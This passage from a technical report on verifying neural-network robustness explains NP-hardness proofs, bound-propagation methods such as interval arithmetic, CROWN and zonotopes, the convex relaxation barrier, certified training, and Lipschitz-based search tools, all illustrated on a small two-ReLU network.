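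Tjeng and colleagues report that MIPVerify was 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at finding the nearest adversarial example. They took the Reluplex times from another paper, so the exact factor is uncertain. The result appears to conflict with Gurobi's poor performance in the Reluplex tests, since Gurobi is also a mixed-integer solver. Katz and colleagues noticed that Gurobi was quick when it didn't have to split and timed out whenever it did. The encoding is a likely reason for the difference, given the effect of the bounds in the table above, but the two papers also used different networks and tasks.

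### Why the problem is NP-complete

Both routes can take exponential time, and complexity theory gives a reason not to expect a method that is always fast. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer, given a suitable hint, can check a "yes" answer in polynomial time, meaning time that grows as a polynomial in the size of the problem. A problem is NP-complete if it is in NP and every problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. Nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem, and finding one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

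The NP-complete question here is whether a counterexample exists. Katz and colleagues proved this by translating 3-SAT, a well-known NP-complete problem, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The network has one input per variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. It computes "not x" as 1 − x and evaluates each clause as

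1 − ReLU(1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃)),

where q₁, q₂ and q₃ are the values of its three terms. This equals 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. The output adds up the clauses, so with n clauses it equals n exactly when the inputs satisfy the formula. A verifier that can tell whether the output ever reaches n has therefore solved the 3-SAT problem.

The difficulty is that a network also accepts inputs between 0 and 1. Suppose one clause is "A or A or A" and the other is "not A or not A or not A". No choice satisfies both, but the input 0.5 does, since the terms in each clause add up to 1.5. Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network to exclude such values. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, showed that it excluded nothing, and replaced it with

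ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½,

which is zero only when x is 0 or 1. Requiring this to be zero for every input makes the translation work. Katz and colleagues also repaired the gap in a later version, in a slightly different way.

Sälzer and Lange found a second gap, in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. The original proof used the counterexample itself as the certificate, but its real values could have too many digits to check quickly. They used the on-off pattern of the ReLUs instead, because fixing the pattern leaves only a linear program, which can be solved in polynomial time. Verification therefore takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, however many inputs the network has. The problem is hard because the pattern has to be chosen, which is why much of the design of Reluplex and MIPVerify goes into settling ReLUs without splitting.

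Simplifying the network doesn't make verification much easier. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (2022), an expanded version of Sälzer and Lange's paper, proves that the problem stays hard when every activation is a ReLU, and that it is in NP for any piecewise linear activation. *Complexity of Injectivity and Verification of ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) shows that proving a property is hard even with one hidden layer and one output, for any threshold and any region with some width in every direction. According to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026), the exact difficulty for smooth activations such as the sigmoid is still a research question.

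NP-completeness concerns the worst case. The proof uses networks constructed to encode logic problems, and a trained network may be far easier to verify, as the MIPVerify results show.

### What changed in October 2026

NP-completeness doesn't determine how much time the hard cases need. To get specific lower bounds, researchers often assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2^(εn) steps for some fixed ε > 0. In October 2026, algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted it. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) gives a running time of 2^(O(n log log n / √log n)), whose exponent grows slightly more slowly than n.

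The proof that verification is NP-complete still stands because it never used the hypothesis. Lower bounds that did use it are now unproven. One of these is in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025), which studied the simple method of listing every linear piece of a network. With d inputs, ℓ layers and at most n neurons per hidden layer, this takes roughly n^((ℓ−1)d) steps. The paper showed that no algorithm could do essentially better if the hypothesis was true. That conclusion might still be correct. The paper's other hardness results do not depend on the hypothesis.

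A slightly weaker bound follows from an older assumption, which Brunner and colleagues propose returning to. The assumption is equivalent to saying that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^(1−ε)) steps for any fixed ε > 0, and the new algorithms are consistent with it. The translation from 3-SAT produces a network whose number of ReLUs, k, grows in proportion to the length of the formula. Under the older assumption, therefore, no algorithm can settle every verification problem in 2^(k^(1−ε)) steps, even with an extra polynomial factor.

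The refutation does not give verifiers a faster algorithm either. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the speed-up carries over only to problems with a compact enough translation into 3-SAT. For several graph problems, the natural translation multiplies the number of variables by about log n, which cancels the gain. A direct translation of a network would also have to encode its arithmetic digit by digit. Even for 3-SAT, *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this design gain nothing below about 2^6000 variables.

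### The assumption of exact arithmetic

A constraint solver that runs out of time returns no verdict, so it can leave a true property unproved. If it finishes and uses exact arithmetic, it returns "holds" if and only if the true maximum is below the threshold. Katz and colleagues proved that Reluplex's rules never lead to a wrong verdict, but their proof assumes real-number arithmetic.

SMT solvers usually calculate exactly, storing each number as a fraction of two whole numbers of any length. The Reluplex implementation used double-precision floating point instead, for speed. Exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower, and a large network can require millions of pivots, each of which would multiply and divide such fractions. Every 5,000 pivots, the implementation measured the accumulated error, and if this exceeded 10^−6, it rebuilt the current equations from the original ones.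 Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these checks increase confidence in the verdicts but do not guarantee soundness. Most mixed-integer solvers also work in floating point and accept solutions that violate a constraint by a small tolerance.

On the small network, an error of one billionth would not affect the answers for 0.8, 0.6 or 0.4. But a solver that returned 0.500000001 would wrongly reject the claim that g is at most 0.5, and one that returned 0.499999999 would wrongly accept the claim that g is always below 0.5.

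## One-sided guarantees from computed bounds

One-sided methods compute only an upper bound U on the true maximum. If U is below the threshold, the property holds. This avoids the case analysis that can take a constraint solver hours.

How close U comes to the true maximum depends mostly on how well the method tracks dependencies between neurons. All the neurons in a network depend on the same input, so their values are related. A method that ignores this must allow for combinations of values that the network never produces. The network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) shows the effect. As before, p = 2x − 1 is the input to the second ReLU, and h₁ and h₂ are the outputs of the two ReLUs.

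### Interval arithmetic

The simplest method gives each neuron a range and forgets everything else about it:

- x lies between −1 and 1, so h₁ lies between 0 and 1.
- p lies between −3 and 1, so h₂ also lies between 0 and 1.
- g = h₁ − h₂ is largest when h₁ is at the top of its range and h₂ is at the bottom, so g is at most 1.

The true maximum is 0.5. The bound is twice that because it combines h₁ = 1, which requires x = 1, with h₂ = 0, which requires x to be at most 0.5. These two ranges alone can't give a better bound, because the score ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x) has the same ranges and always equals x, so its maximum is 1.

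Applying this to a whole network is called interval bound propagation (IBP). Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, describe each layer's ranges by their centres and half-widths. If the inputs to an affine step have centres m and half-widths r, its outputs have centres Wm + b and half-widths |W|r, where |W| is the table of weights without its minus signs. For the second neuron, the centre is 2·0 − 1 = −1 and the half-width is 2·1 = 2, so the range is −3 to 1. The ReLU then acts on the two ends of each range. The calculation takes about as much computation as running the network twice, but each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, so the error tends to grow with depth.

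### The triangle relaxation

A tighter method keeps each ReLU's output tied to its own input. Suppose that a ReLU's input z lies between l and u, with l negative and u positive. On a graph, the ReLU is a bent line from (l, 0) to (0, 0) to (u, u). The smallest convex shape that contains it is the triangle with those three corners, which three inequalities describe:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

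Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, trace this relaxation to Ehlers, who developed the solver Planet. Replacing every ReLU with a triangle makes all the constraints linear, so a linear programming solver can find the maximum.

For the first ReLU in the small network, the top edge of the triangle is h₁ ≤ (x + 1)/2. For the second, only the two lower edges matter, because g gets larger as h₂ gets smaller. Together they give

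g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − max(0, 2x − 1).

The right-hand side rises until x = 0.5 and then falls, so its maximum is 0.75. The mixed-integer solver in the previous section started from the same number, because letting its on-off variables take fractional values replaces each ReLU with this triangle.

The triangle relaxation requires bounds l and u for every ReLU, and finding the tightest ones means solving two more linear programs per neuron. As Salman and colleagues point out, a practical network can have millions of neurons, so a verifier needs a faster way to compute the bounds.

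### CROWN and α-CROWN

CROWN, a method from 2018, replaces the linear program with substitution. It bounds each undecided ReLU by one line above and one line below. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line gives the bound h ≥ αz, which is valid for any slope α from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. Wherever a neuron has a positive coefficient, it substitutes the upper line, and wherever the coefficient is negative, it substitutes the lower line. In the small network, h₁ has coefficient 1 and h₂ has coefficient −1, so

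g ≤ (x + 1)/2 − α(2x − 1) = 0.5 + α + (0.5 − 2α)x.

In a deeper network, the same substitution continues layer by layer until only the input is left. The result is a linear function of the input, and its maximum over a box is easy to read off, since each input value should be at one end of its range. Here the slope makes a large difference:

| Lower slope α | Bound as a function of x | Maximum |
|---|---|---|
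| 0 | 0.5 + 0.5x | 1, at x = 1 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.75, everywhere |
| 1 | 1.5 − 1.5x | 3, at x = −1 |

CROWN's usual rule is to choose slope 0 if the input range extends further below zero than above, and slope 1 otherwise. This keeps the area between the two lines small. The second ReLU's range is −3 to 1, so the rule gives slope 0 and a bound of 1, which is no better than the bound from interval arithmetic.

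α-CROWN adjusts the slopes to suit the question. According to Ladner and colleagues, it does this by gradient ascent, which means taking repeated small steps in whichever direction improves the bound. For the small network the maximum is 1 − α for slopes up to 0.25 and 3α for larger slopes, so the best slope is 0.25 and the bound is 0.75. The method stays sound even if it stops before finding the best slope, because every slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound.

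α-CROWN and the triangle relaxation give the same number because the best slopes always recover the triangle's bound when the ranges of the ReLU inputs are fixed. In a deep network, α-CROWN can give a tighter bound because it simultaneously adjusts the slopes that determine those ranges.

### Zonotopes and DeepPoly

Other researchers reached similar calculations through abstract interpretation, which encloses the possible values in simple shapes. One such shape, the zonotope, describes each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of shared symbols, each ranging from −1 to 1. A symbol shared by two neurons captures how their values vary together, and it can cancel when one value is subtracted from the other.

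In the small network, x can serve as the first symbol because it already runs from −1 to 1. Each ReLU then adds a new symbol to cover its approximation error, by placing the output between two parallel lines:

- h₁ = 0.25 + 0.5x + 0.25e₁
- h₂ = 0.125 + 0.5x + 0.375e₂
- g = h₁ − h₂ = 0.125 + 0.25e₁ − 0.375e₂

The x terms cancel, and the largest possible value of g is 0.125 + 0.25 + 0.375 = 0.75. This is better than CROWN's result with slope 0, but only by luck. The parallel upper and lower lines share the slope u/(u − l), which for the second ReLU is 0.25, the best lower slope.

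DeepPoly, like CROWN, drops this restriction. For each neuron, it stores a range and two linear bounds in terms of earlier neurons. It also substitutes these bounds backwards. Salman and colleagues report that both methods outperform the earlier ones that use parallel lines.

Less restricted shapes enclose a set of points more tightly. Huang and colleagues enclose the points (1, 0), (0, 2), (1, 2) and (2, 1) in a box of area 4, a zonotope of area 3, and the smallest polygon, which has an area of 2. But unrestricted polyhedra, which are the higher-dimensional equivalent of polygons, require a great deal of computation with hundreds of neurons. DeepPoly limits the computation by allowing only two linear bounds per neuron.

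### What the bounds settle

The table applies each bound to the four questions about the small network.

| Method | Upper bound | Below 0.8? | Below 0.6? | At most 0.5? | Below 0.4? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval arithmetic | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| CROWN with slope 0 | 1 | unknown | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Zonotope | 0.75 | holds | unknown | unknown | unknown |
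| α-CROWN with slope 0.25 | 0.75 | holds | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 | holds | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Correct answer | 0.5 (true maximum) | holds | holds | holds | violated |

With a bound of 0.75, "unknown" is the right answer to the last three questions, because two of the claims are true and one is false.

The input where a relaxation reaches its maximum can still help find a counterexample. The triangle relaxation peaks at x = 0.5, where it allows h₁ to be 0.75, although the real ReLU returns 0.5. Running the real network on this input gives a score of 0.5, which disproves the claim that g stays below 0.4. This test, not the bound, justifies the verdict "violated". CROWN with slope 0 peaks at x = 1, where the real score is 0, so that input is not a counterexample.

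### The Lipschitz margin check

A single Lipschitz constant for the whole network can also give a bound. If g has Lipschitz constant L, then g can't rise by more than Lr within a distance r of an input.

For a classifier, this leads to a short test, which Murray (2026) gives in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*. The label is safe within radius ε of an image if the winning class's lead over every other class j is greater than L_j·ε, where L_j is a Lipschitz constant for the difference between the two outputs. For example, if the winning class leads its only rival by 2 and the constant is 5, a change of size r can reduce the lead by at most 5r, so the label is safe for any radius below 0.4.

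Some authors use one constant L for the whole list of outputs, with both input and output changes measured as straight-line distance. In that case, *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) requires the lead to be greater than √2·L·ε. The factor of √2 is needed because the winner's output can fall while the rival's rises. If each changes by 1, the list of outputs moves a distance of √2 but the lead shrinks by 2.

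The check takes milliseconds per image, because it needs only one run of the network and a few comparisons. The hard part is finding a small enough L. The standard approach multiplies the layers' constants. An affine step's constant is the largest factor by which its weights can stretch a change in the input, and a ReLU's is 1. The product is a valid constant, but it can be larger than necessary, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. In the small network, the two affine steps have constants √5 and √2, so the product is about 3.2, although the slope of g is never steeper than 1. Since g(0) = 0, the product gives an upper bound of about 3.2 on g over the region. Even the best constant, 1, gives an upper bound of 1, which settles none of the four questions.

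For an ordinary network, a large lead for the winning class is little evidence of robustness. Brau and colleagues give an example in which the winning class of ResNet-56, a standard image classifier, led by 10.2 on one image, but altering the image by a distance of only about 0.07 eliminated the lead. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24.

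Researchers build such networks by restricting the weights so that no layer can enlarge a change in its input, then training the network to score the correct class well above the others. Until recently, most of these networks had at most 32 million parameters. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled the approach to between one and two billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they improved the share of images both classified correctly and certified at radius 1 by up to 8% over earlier Lipschitz networks. The approach does not extend easily to transformers, the design behind most language models, because their standard attention step has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

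### The convex relaxation barrier

CROWN, DeepPoly, zonotopes and the triangle relaxation all treat one neuron at a time. Salman and colleagues asked how tight the bounds from such methods could get. The triangle is the tightest convex relaxation of a single ReLU, so given the same ranges for the ReLU inputs, none of these methods can prove an upper bound below the triangle relaxation's maximum. In the small network those ranges are already exact, so no such method can prove an upper bound below 0.75.

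Dual methods that keep the exact ReLU, rather than replacing it by a triangle, have the same limit. *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks* uses such a method, which assigns a penalty to violating each constraint and computes a bound from the penalties. Salman and colleagues proved that the best bound obtainable this way is exactly the triangle's. Roughly, for fixed penalties the problem splits into a separate linear problem for each neuron. A linear function has the same maximum on a bent line as on the triangle around it, so replacing the ReLU by the triangle does not change the bound.

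A limit matters only if existing methods are close to it and it is far from the true value. To check both conditions, Salman and colleagues computed the best possible bound of this kind for a range of networks trained on MNIST or on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour images in ten classes. This took more than 22 years of processor time. They compared the results with a fast dual method from 2018 and with an attack that searches for adversarial examples.

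The best possible relaxation increased the provably safe pixel change only slightly. The smallest harmful change that the attack found was still 1.5 to 5 times larger than the provably safe one. Part of this gap could exist because the attack missed the nearest adversarial examples. But much of the gap also remained when the researchers compared the relaxation's error rates with exact results from a mixed-integer solver. Computing the same relaxation faster would therefore not have closed the gap.

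### Ways past the barrier

Relaxing several neurons together removes the limit. As x moves from −1 to 1 in the small network, h₁ and h₂ always satisfy two inequalities:

- h₁ − h₂ ≤ (x + 1)/3
- h₁ − h₂ ≤ 1 − x

Adding three times the first inequality to the second gives 4(h₁ − h₂) ≤ 2, so g is at most 0.5, which is its exact maximum. This bound settles three of the four questions and leaves only the false claim about 0.4 unknown. Neither inequality follows from the two triangles, because each inequality links the outputs of both ReLUs. Multi-neuron relaxations derive such inequalities only within small groups of neurons, because the number of possible groups and inequalities grows very quickly.

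The two inequalities are also cutting planes, which are linear inequalities that the real network always satisfies but some point of the relaxation violates. The triangle relaxation's peak, with x = 0.5, h₁ = 0.75 and h₂ = 0, violates both. Ladner and colleagues list two cutting-plane techniques in α,β-CROWN, the tool that won the 2026 competition. GCP-CROWN adds cutting planes to bound propagation, and BICCOS derives new ones from cases the tool has already ruled out.

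*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) passes the barrier while still relaxing one neuron at a time. It treats each neuron as a function of all the outputs that feed into it, instead of just their weighted sum. The resulting relaxation can be much tighter than the triangle, and a fast propagation method based on it outperformed the best possible method within the barrier. This relaxation would not help with the small network, where each ReLU depends on a single input and the triangle is already the tightest choice.

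Another way to tighten the bounds is to use curved constraints. Semidefinite relaxations, which constrain products of neuron values, lie outside the framework of Salman and colleagues. *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations* (2026) uses a related kind of constraint and tests it on networks including one with about 1.05 million parameters. Splitting the region or the ReLUs into cases also tightens the bounds.

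None of these methods makes verification easy in general. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* notes that finding the tightest relaxation of an entire network is as hard as the original problem.

### Training networks that are easy to verify

Instead of improving the bounds, researchers can change the network so that simple bounds are good enough. They call this certified training.

Ordinary training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Training for robustness would ideally reduce the highest loss over all allowed alterations of an image, but computing this exactly is as hard as verification. Adversarial training instead reduces the loss on the worst alteration that an attack finds, which is a lower bound on the highest loss. Certified training reduces an upper bound, calculated from bounds on the network's outputs. When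 this upper bound is low enough, it proves that the network is robust on that image.

Adversarial training produces networks that withstand attacks but are very hard to verify. In Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, one such network classified 88.67% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, and 72.41% under a strong set of attacks that changed colour values by up to 2/255 (two steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255). Yet a leading verifier, given 1,000 seconds per image, proved robustness for none of the first ten images.

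In certified training, networks trained with interval arithmetic usually do better than networks trained with tighter relaxations, even though interval arithmetic gives the loosest bounds. Melis and colleagues cite two explanations. The first is that tighter relaxations make the training objective jump as the weights change, so it is harder to optimise. The second is that training with intervals leads to weights for which interval arithmetic loses less precision, so the bounds are no longer so loose on the finished network.

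The drawback is lower accuracy on ordinary images. Newer methods reduce it by mixing the two targets. MTL-IBP, for example, minimises

α × (loss from interval bounds) + (1 − α) × (loss under attack),

where α is now a weight between 0 and 1, unrelated to CROWN's slopes. SABR instead applies interval arithmetic to a small box around the attack's worst input. These targets are no longer upper bounds on the worst loss, so a low value proves nothing. The guarantee comes from running a sound verifier on the finished network.

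These networks also need a stronger verifier. Kaulen and colleagues list results for an MTL-IBP network that classified 80.11% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. Fast bounds certified 51.35% of the images at a perturbation radius of 2/255, and a complete verifier raised this to 63.24%. For an earlier network trained with intervals alone, 52.85% of the images were certified, but only 66.84% were classified correctly. Kaulen and colleagues argue that the field should return to networks that fast methods can verify, instead of relying on ever longer verification times.

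The latest methods add a teacher, an adversarially trained network that the new network learns to imitate. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduced CC-Dist, which trains the new network to match the teacher's internal values. AD-CERT, from Melis and colleagues, trains it to match the teacher's output probabilities. For CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the AD-CERT network's standard accuracy was about nine percentage points below its teacher's, but the verifier certified 65.08% of the images, close to the 68.39% that the network still classified correctly under attack.

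The table gives some of the best recent results. Standard accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Certified accuracy is the share for which the network is correct and a verifier proves it robust. TinyImageNet has 200 classes and ImageNet64 has 1,000, and both contain photographs reduced to 64 by 64 pixels. "Retuned" means that Kaulen and colleagues searched for better training settings for an existing method.

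| Images | Largest pixel change | Method | Standard accuracy | Certified accuracy | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | IBP, retuned | 98.52% | 94.00% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | SABR, retuned | 81.96% | 64.11% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | Melis and colleagues |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | AD-CERT | 53.69% | 35.84% | Melis and colleagues |
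| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | SortNet | 54.84% | 40.39% | Melis and colleagues |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 43.86% | 27.61% | De Palma |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | MTL-IBP, retuned | 39.75% | 30.67% | Kaulen and colleagues |
| ImageNet64 | 1/255 | CC-Dist | 28.62% | 14.12% | De Palma |

Certified accuracy is high for handwritten digits but falls quickly for harder images and larger input changes. For changes of up to 8/255 on CIFAR-10, recent methods have hardly improved on plain interval training, which reached 35.35% certified accuracy with careful tuning, against 35.84% for AD-CERT. SortNet, an older design with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and no ReLUs, does better than both. De Palma suspects that ReLU networks are fundamentally limited at this size of change.

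The retuned figures are probably somewhat optimistic. Kaulen and colleagues followed the common practice of choosing training settings based on results on the test images. When they chose the settings for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 using separate images, every method did worse on the test set. A similar network would probably have a lower certified accuracy on new images, though this doesn't make any individual proof less valid.

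## Converging bounds from repeated splitting

A one-sided method that answers "unknown" for a whole input region may still succeed on smaller parts of it. In a smaller part, the neurons have narrower ranges and fewer ReLUs can switch, so the upper bound is usually tighter. Converging methods exploit this with a simple loop:

1. Split the input region into pieces.
2. Compute an upper bound on g for each piece. The largest of these bounds is an upper bound on the true maximum.
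3. Run the network on inputs from the pieces. The highest score so far is a lower bound on the true maximum.
4. Stop if the two bounds settle the threshold or are close enough together. Otherwise, split the piece with the largest upper bound and repeat.

The method can discard any piece whose upper bound is no higher than the best score found so far, because that piece can't contain a higher score. The versions below differ mainly in how they bound a piece and where they cut it.

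### Upper bounds from a Lipschitz constant

*Reachability Analysis of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees* (Ruan, Huang and Kwiatkowska, 2018) presents DeepGO, a tool that needs only a way to run the network and a Lipschitz constant L for the score. The paper describes the search for a minimum, and the search for a maximum is symmetric.

Suppose the network has one input, which ranges from a to b, and DeepGO has run it at both ends. To the right of a, the score can't exceed g(a) + L(x − a). To the left of b, it can't exceed g(b) + L(b − x). On a graph, these two lines meet in a peak, and averaging them gives its height:

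upper bound = (g(a) + g(b))/2 + L(b − a)/2.

DeepGO next runs the network at the input below the peak and cuts the interval there. Each of the two new intervals has a peak whose height is the average of the old peak's height and the new score. After several cuts, the upper bound is a sawtooth curve resting on the graph of g.

For the small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), the smallest Lipschitz constant is 1. Adding the steepest slopes of the two ReLU terms gives a cruder constant of 3. The table shows how the bounds change with repeated splitting for each constant.

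| Inputs evaluated | Highest score | Upper bound with L = 1 | Upper bound with L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 and 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| also 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| also 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| also −0.5 | 0.5 | finished | 1.0 |
| also 1/3 and 2/3 | 0.5 | finished | 0.75 |
| also −0.75 and −0.25 | 0.5 | finished | 0.67 |
| four more between 0 and 1 | 0.5 | finished | 0.56 |

With L = 1, the gap closes after four evaluations. (The peaks over −0.5 and 0.5 are equally high after the third, so an unlucky choice between them would require one more.) With L = 3, it takes seven evaluations to prove that g stays below 0.8 and 13 to prove that it stays below 0.6. From then on, every four evaluations divide the gap by three. The gap never reaches zero, so the claim that g is at most 0.5 stays unproved.

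The number of evaluations is limited. As long as the gap is larger than ε, the next input is more than ε/L away from both its neighbours, because the line from each neighbour must rise by more than ε to reach the peak. At most L(b − a)/ε + 1 such inputs fit between a and b. The number of evaluations therefore grows in proportion to the length of the interval, as Ruan and colleagues also concluded, and to L.

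### Estimating the constant

A smaller constant makes DeepGO faster, so Ruan and colleagues also give a way to estimate the constant during the search. The method takes the steepest slope between neighbouring inputs evaluated so far and multiplies it by a factor slightly above 1. *Model-Agnostic Reachability Analysis on Deep Neural Networks* (2023), which develops the approach further, estimates the constant in the same way.

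Ruan and colleagues argue that this doesn't harm convergence, because the estimate eventually exceeds the true constant as the evaluated inputs fill the interval. But an estimate that is too low can end the search before they do. On the small network, the first two evaluations, at −1 and 1, both give 0. The steepest slope so far is 0, so the estimated constant and the upper bound are both 0. A search that relied on this estimate alone would stop and report a maximum of 0, when the true maximum is 0.5. It would also wrongly certify that g stays below 0.4.

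When such a search stops, its lower bound is still valid because that bound is the score of a real input. The upper bound is only an estimate. A guaranteed upper bound requires a proven constant, such as the product of the layers' constants.

### Why the cost grows with the number of inputs

For several inputs, DeepGO nests one search inside another. With two inputs, the outer search varies the first. For each value it tries, an inner search finds the highest score over all values of the second. If each search took 13 evaluations, as in the example, two inputs would take 169 and eight inputs about 816 million. The inner searches stop with a small gap, which makes the outer search less exact, but Ruan and colleagues show that these errors add up from level to level rather than multiplying. Their tool reduces the work by comparing all unfinished searches and continuing the most promising one.

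Cleverer ordering can't remove this growth in general. An evaluation at x rules out violations only within a distance of (c − g(x))/L, so the method has to cover the region with neighbourhoods of about this size. With n inputs, halving their size multiplies the number needed by about 2^n. A looser constant L also shrinks the neighbourhoods, so tripling it with eight inputs can multiply the work by 3^8, or 6,561.

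The number of neurons matters much less, because each evaluation is only one run of the network. In one test, Ruan and colleagues used six two-input networks and stopped when the gap between the bounds reached 0.01. They took the running times for Reluplex and Sherlock, the two constraint-based tools in the comparison, from another paper.

| Network | Sherlock | Reluplex | DeepGO |
|---|---|---|---|
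| 1 layer, 100 neurons | 1.9 s | 1 min 55 s | 0.4 s |
| 1 layer, 1,000 neurons | 7 min 58 s | timeout | 1.8 s |
| 6 layers, 250 neurons | 9 min 48 s | timeout | 15.1 s |

A network with only two inputs is close to the ideal case for this method. Ruan and colleagues say the method's performance doesn't depend on the size of the network, but that holds only for a given Lipschitz constant L. When L is bounded by multiplying the layers' constants, the bound tends to grow with depth, and a larger bound requires more evaluations.

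DeepGO can also handle layers that constraint solvers of the time could not, such as sigmoid and softmax layers, because it needs only a Lipschitz constant for each layer. Ruan and colleagues used it on seven MNIST classifiers with 5 to 19 layers. They shrank the images to 14 by 14 pixels and let only eight pixels vary, each over the full range from black to white. For one image of a 0, the network's confidence in the right label started at 99.95% and could fall no lower than 74.36%, so no change to those eight pixels could alter the label. For an image of a 9, one network's confidence stayed above 94%, while another's could fall to 1.8%. None of the seven networks was safe for every image and every group of pixels. The other 188 pixels stayed fixed, so these results don't cover small changes to the whole image.

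### Finite grids

Other methods replace the region with a finite grid of inputs and search the grid. *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2016) introduced the earliest of these, DLV. The user specifies a set of small changes to an image, such as raising or lowering certain pixels by a fixed step. DLV applies these changes in sequence, in every allowed combination, and checks whether the label changes. It can also search the outputs of hidden layers. If it finds no label change in one layer, it moves to the next and searches with finer steps, using the SMT solver Z3 to check that the finer steps reproduce the coarser ones.

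The search covers every grid point, but the label could still change between them. DLV's answer of "safe" therefore applies to the whole region only if the steps are "minimal", meaning that any label change within a step also shows up at one of its ends. The paper proves this but adds that computing minimal steps is impractical. Each pixel in a real image takes one of 256 values, so a search could in principle avoid the problem by going through them in single steps, but this would also take far too long. To save time, DLV splits the pixels into groups and makes the further assumption that the groups are independent. Liu and colleagues classify DLV as sound only when its search tree is minimal, and they note that the tree in their own implementation may not be.

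A Lipschitz constant can turn tests on a grid of inputs into a proof. The beginning of the report gave seven evenly spaced inputs on which the small network scores at most 1/3, even though it exceeds 0.4 elsewhere. Every input in the region is within 1/6 of one of the seven. With L = 1, the score can rise by at most 1/6 over that distance, so g is at most 1/3 + 1/6 = 0.5 everywhere in the region. The seven tests, which proved nothing on their own, now prove three of the four claims about the network. The false claim about 0.4 remains unproved. With L = 3, the tests prove only that g is at most about 0.83.

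Wu, Wicker and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-Based Approximate Verification of Deep Neural Networks with Provable Guarantees*, turned this reasoning into a condition for classifiers. Let D be the distance between opposite corners of a grid cell, so that every image in the region is within D/2 of a grid point. At each grid point, the winning label's lead over every other label j must be at least

(L_w + L_j) × D/2,

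where L_w and L_j are Lipschitz constants for the two labels' outputs. The lead then can't become negative before the next grid point takes over. The size of D depends on how the user measures distance. For a grid with spacing τ on 784 pixels, D is τ if only the largest pixel change counts, 28τ for straight-line distance and 784τ for the sum of the changes.

The DeepGame tool uses the grid to find the safe radius, the distance from an image to the nearest misclassified one. In the earlier example of the small network, the threshold is 0.4, L = 1 and the grid points are 0, 0.15, 0.3, 0.45 and so on. The first violation on the grid is at 0.45, so the safe radius around 0 is at most 0.45. At 0.3 the score is 0.1 below the threshold, and it can rise by only 0.075 within half a grid step, so there is no violation up to 0.375. The true radius, 0.4, lies between these bounds. If the only known constant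 were 3, the point 0.3 would fail the check, and the grid would guarantee a radius of only 0.225.

A grid on many pixels is too large to list, so DeepGame treats the search as a two-player game. One player chooses a group of pixels and the other changes pixels within it, and they cooperate to reach the nearest misclassified image. Monte Carlo tree search lowers the upper bound on the safe radius by finding misclassified images. A second algorithm, A*, never overestimates the remaining distance, so it gives a rising lower bound. The two bounds converge on the safe radius for the grid, and the true radius can be smaller than that by at most D/2.

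This last guarantee holds only if the grid is fine enough. Wu and colleagues note that a tight Lipschitz constant is hard to estimate, so they assume that one exists and let the user choose the spacing. If the user doesn't check the condition on the leads, the bounds hold for the grid but not necessarily for the images between grid points. The condition is hardest to meet near the misclassified images, where the lead shrinks towards zero.

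DeepTRE, a related tool from 2019, measures the size of a change to an image by how many pixels differ, regardless of how much each one changes. According to the survey by Huang and colleagues, it bounds the average safe radius over a test set, improving both bounds step by step and processing many images at once on a graphics processor. A proof has to cover every choice of pixels, and the number of choices grows quickly as more pixels are allowed to change. In an image with 784 pixels, there are 306,936 ways to pick two and about 80 million ways to pick three.

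Bensalem and colleagues divide robustness verifiers into those limited by the number of neurons and those limited by the number of inputs that can vary. DeepGO and the grid methods belong to the second group, so they are of limited use when every pixel of an image can change slightly.

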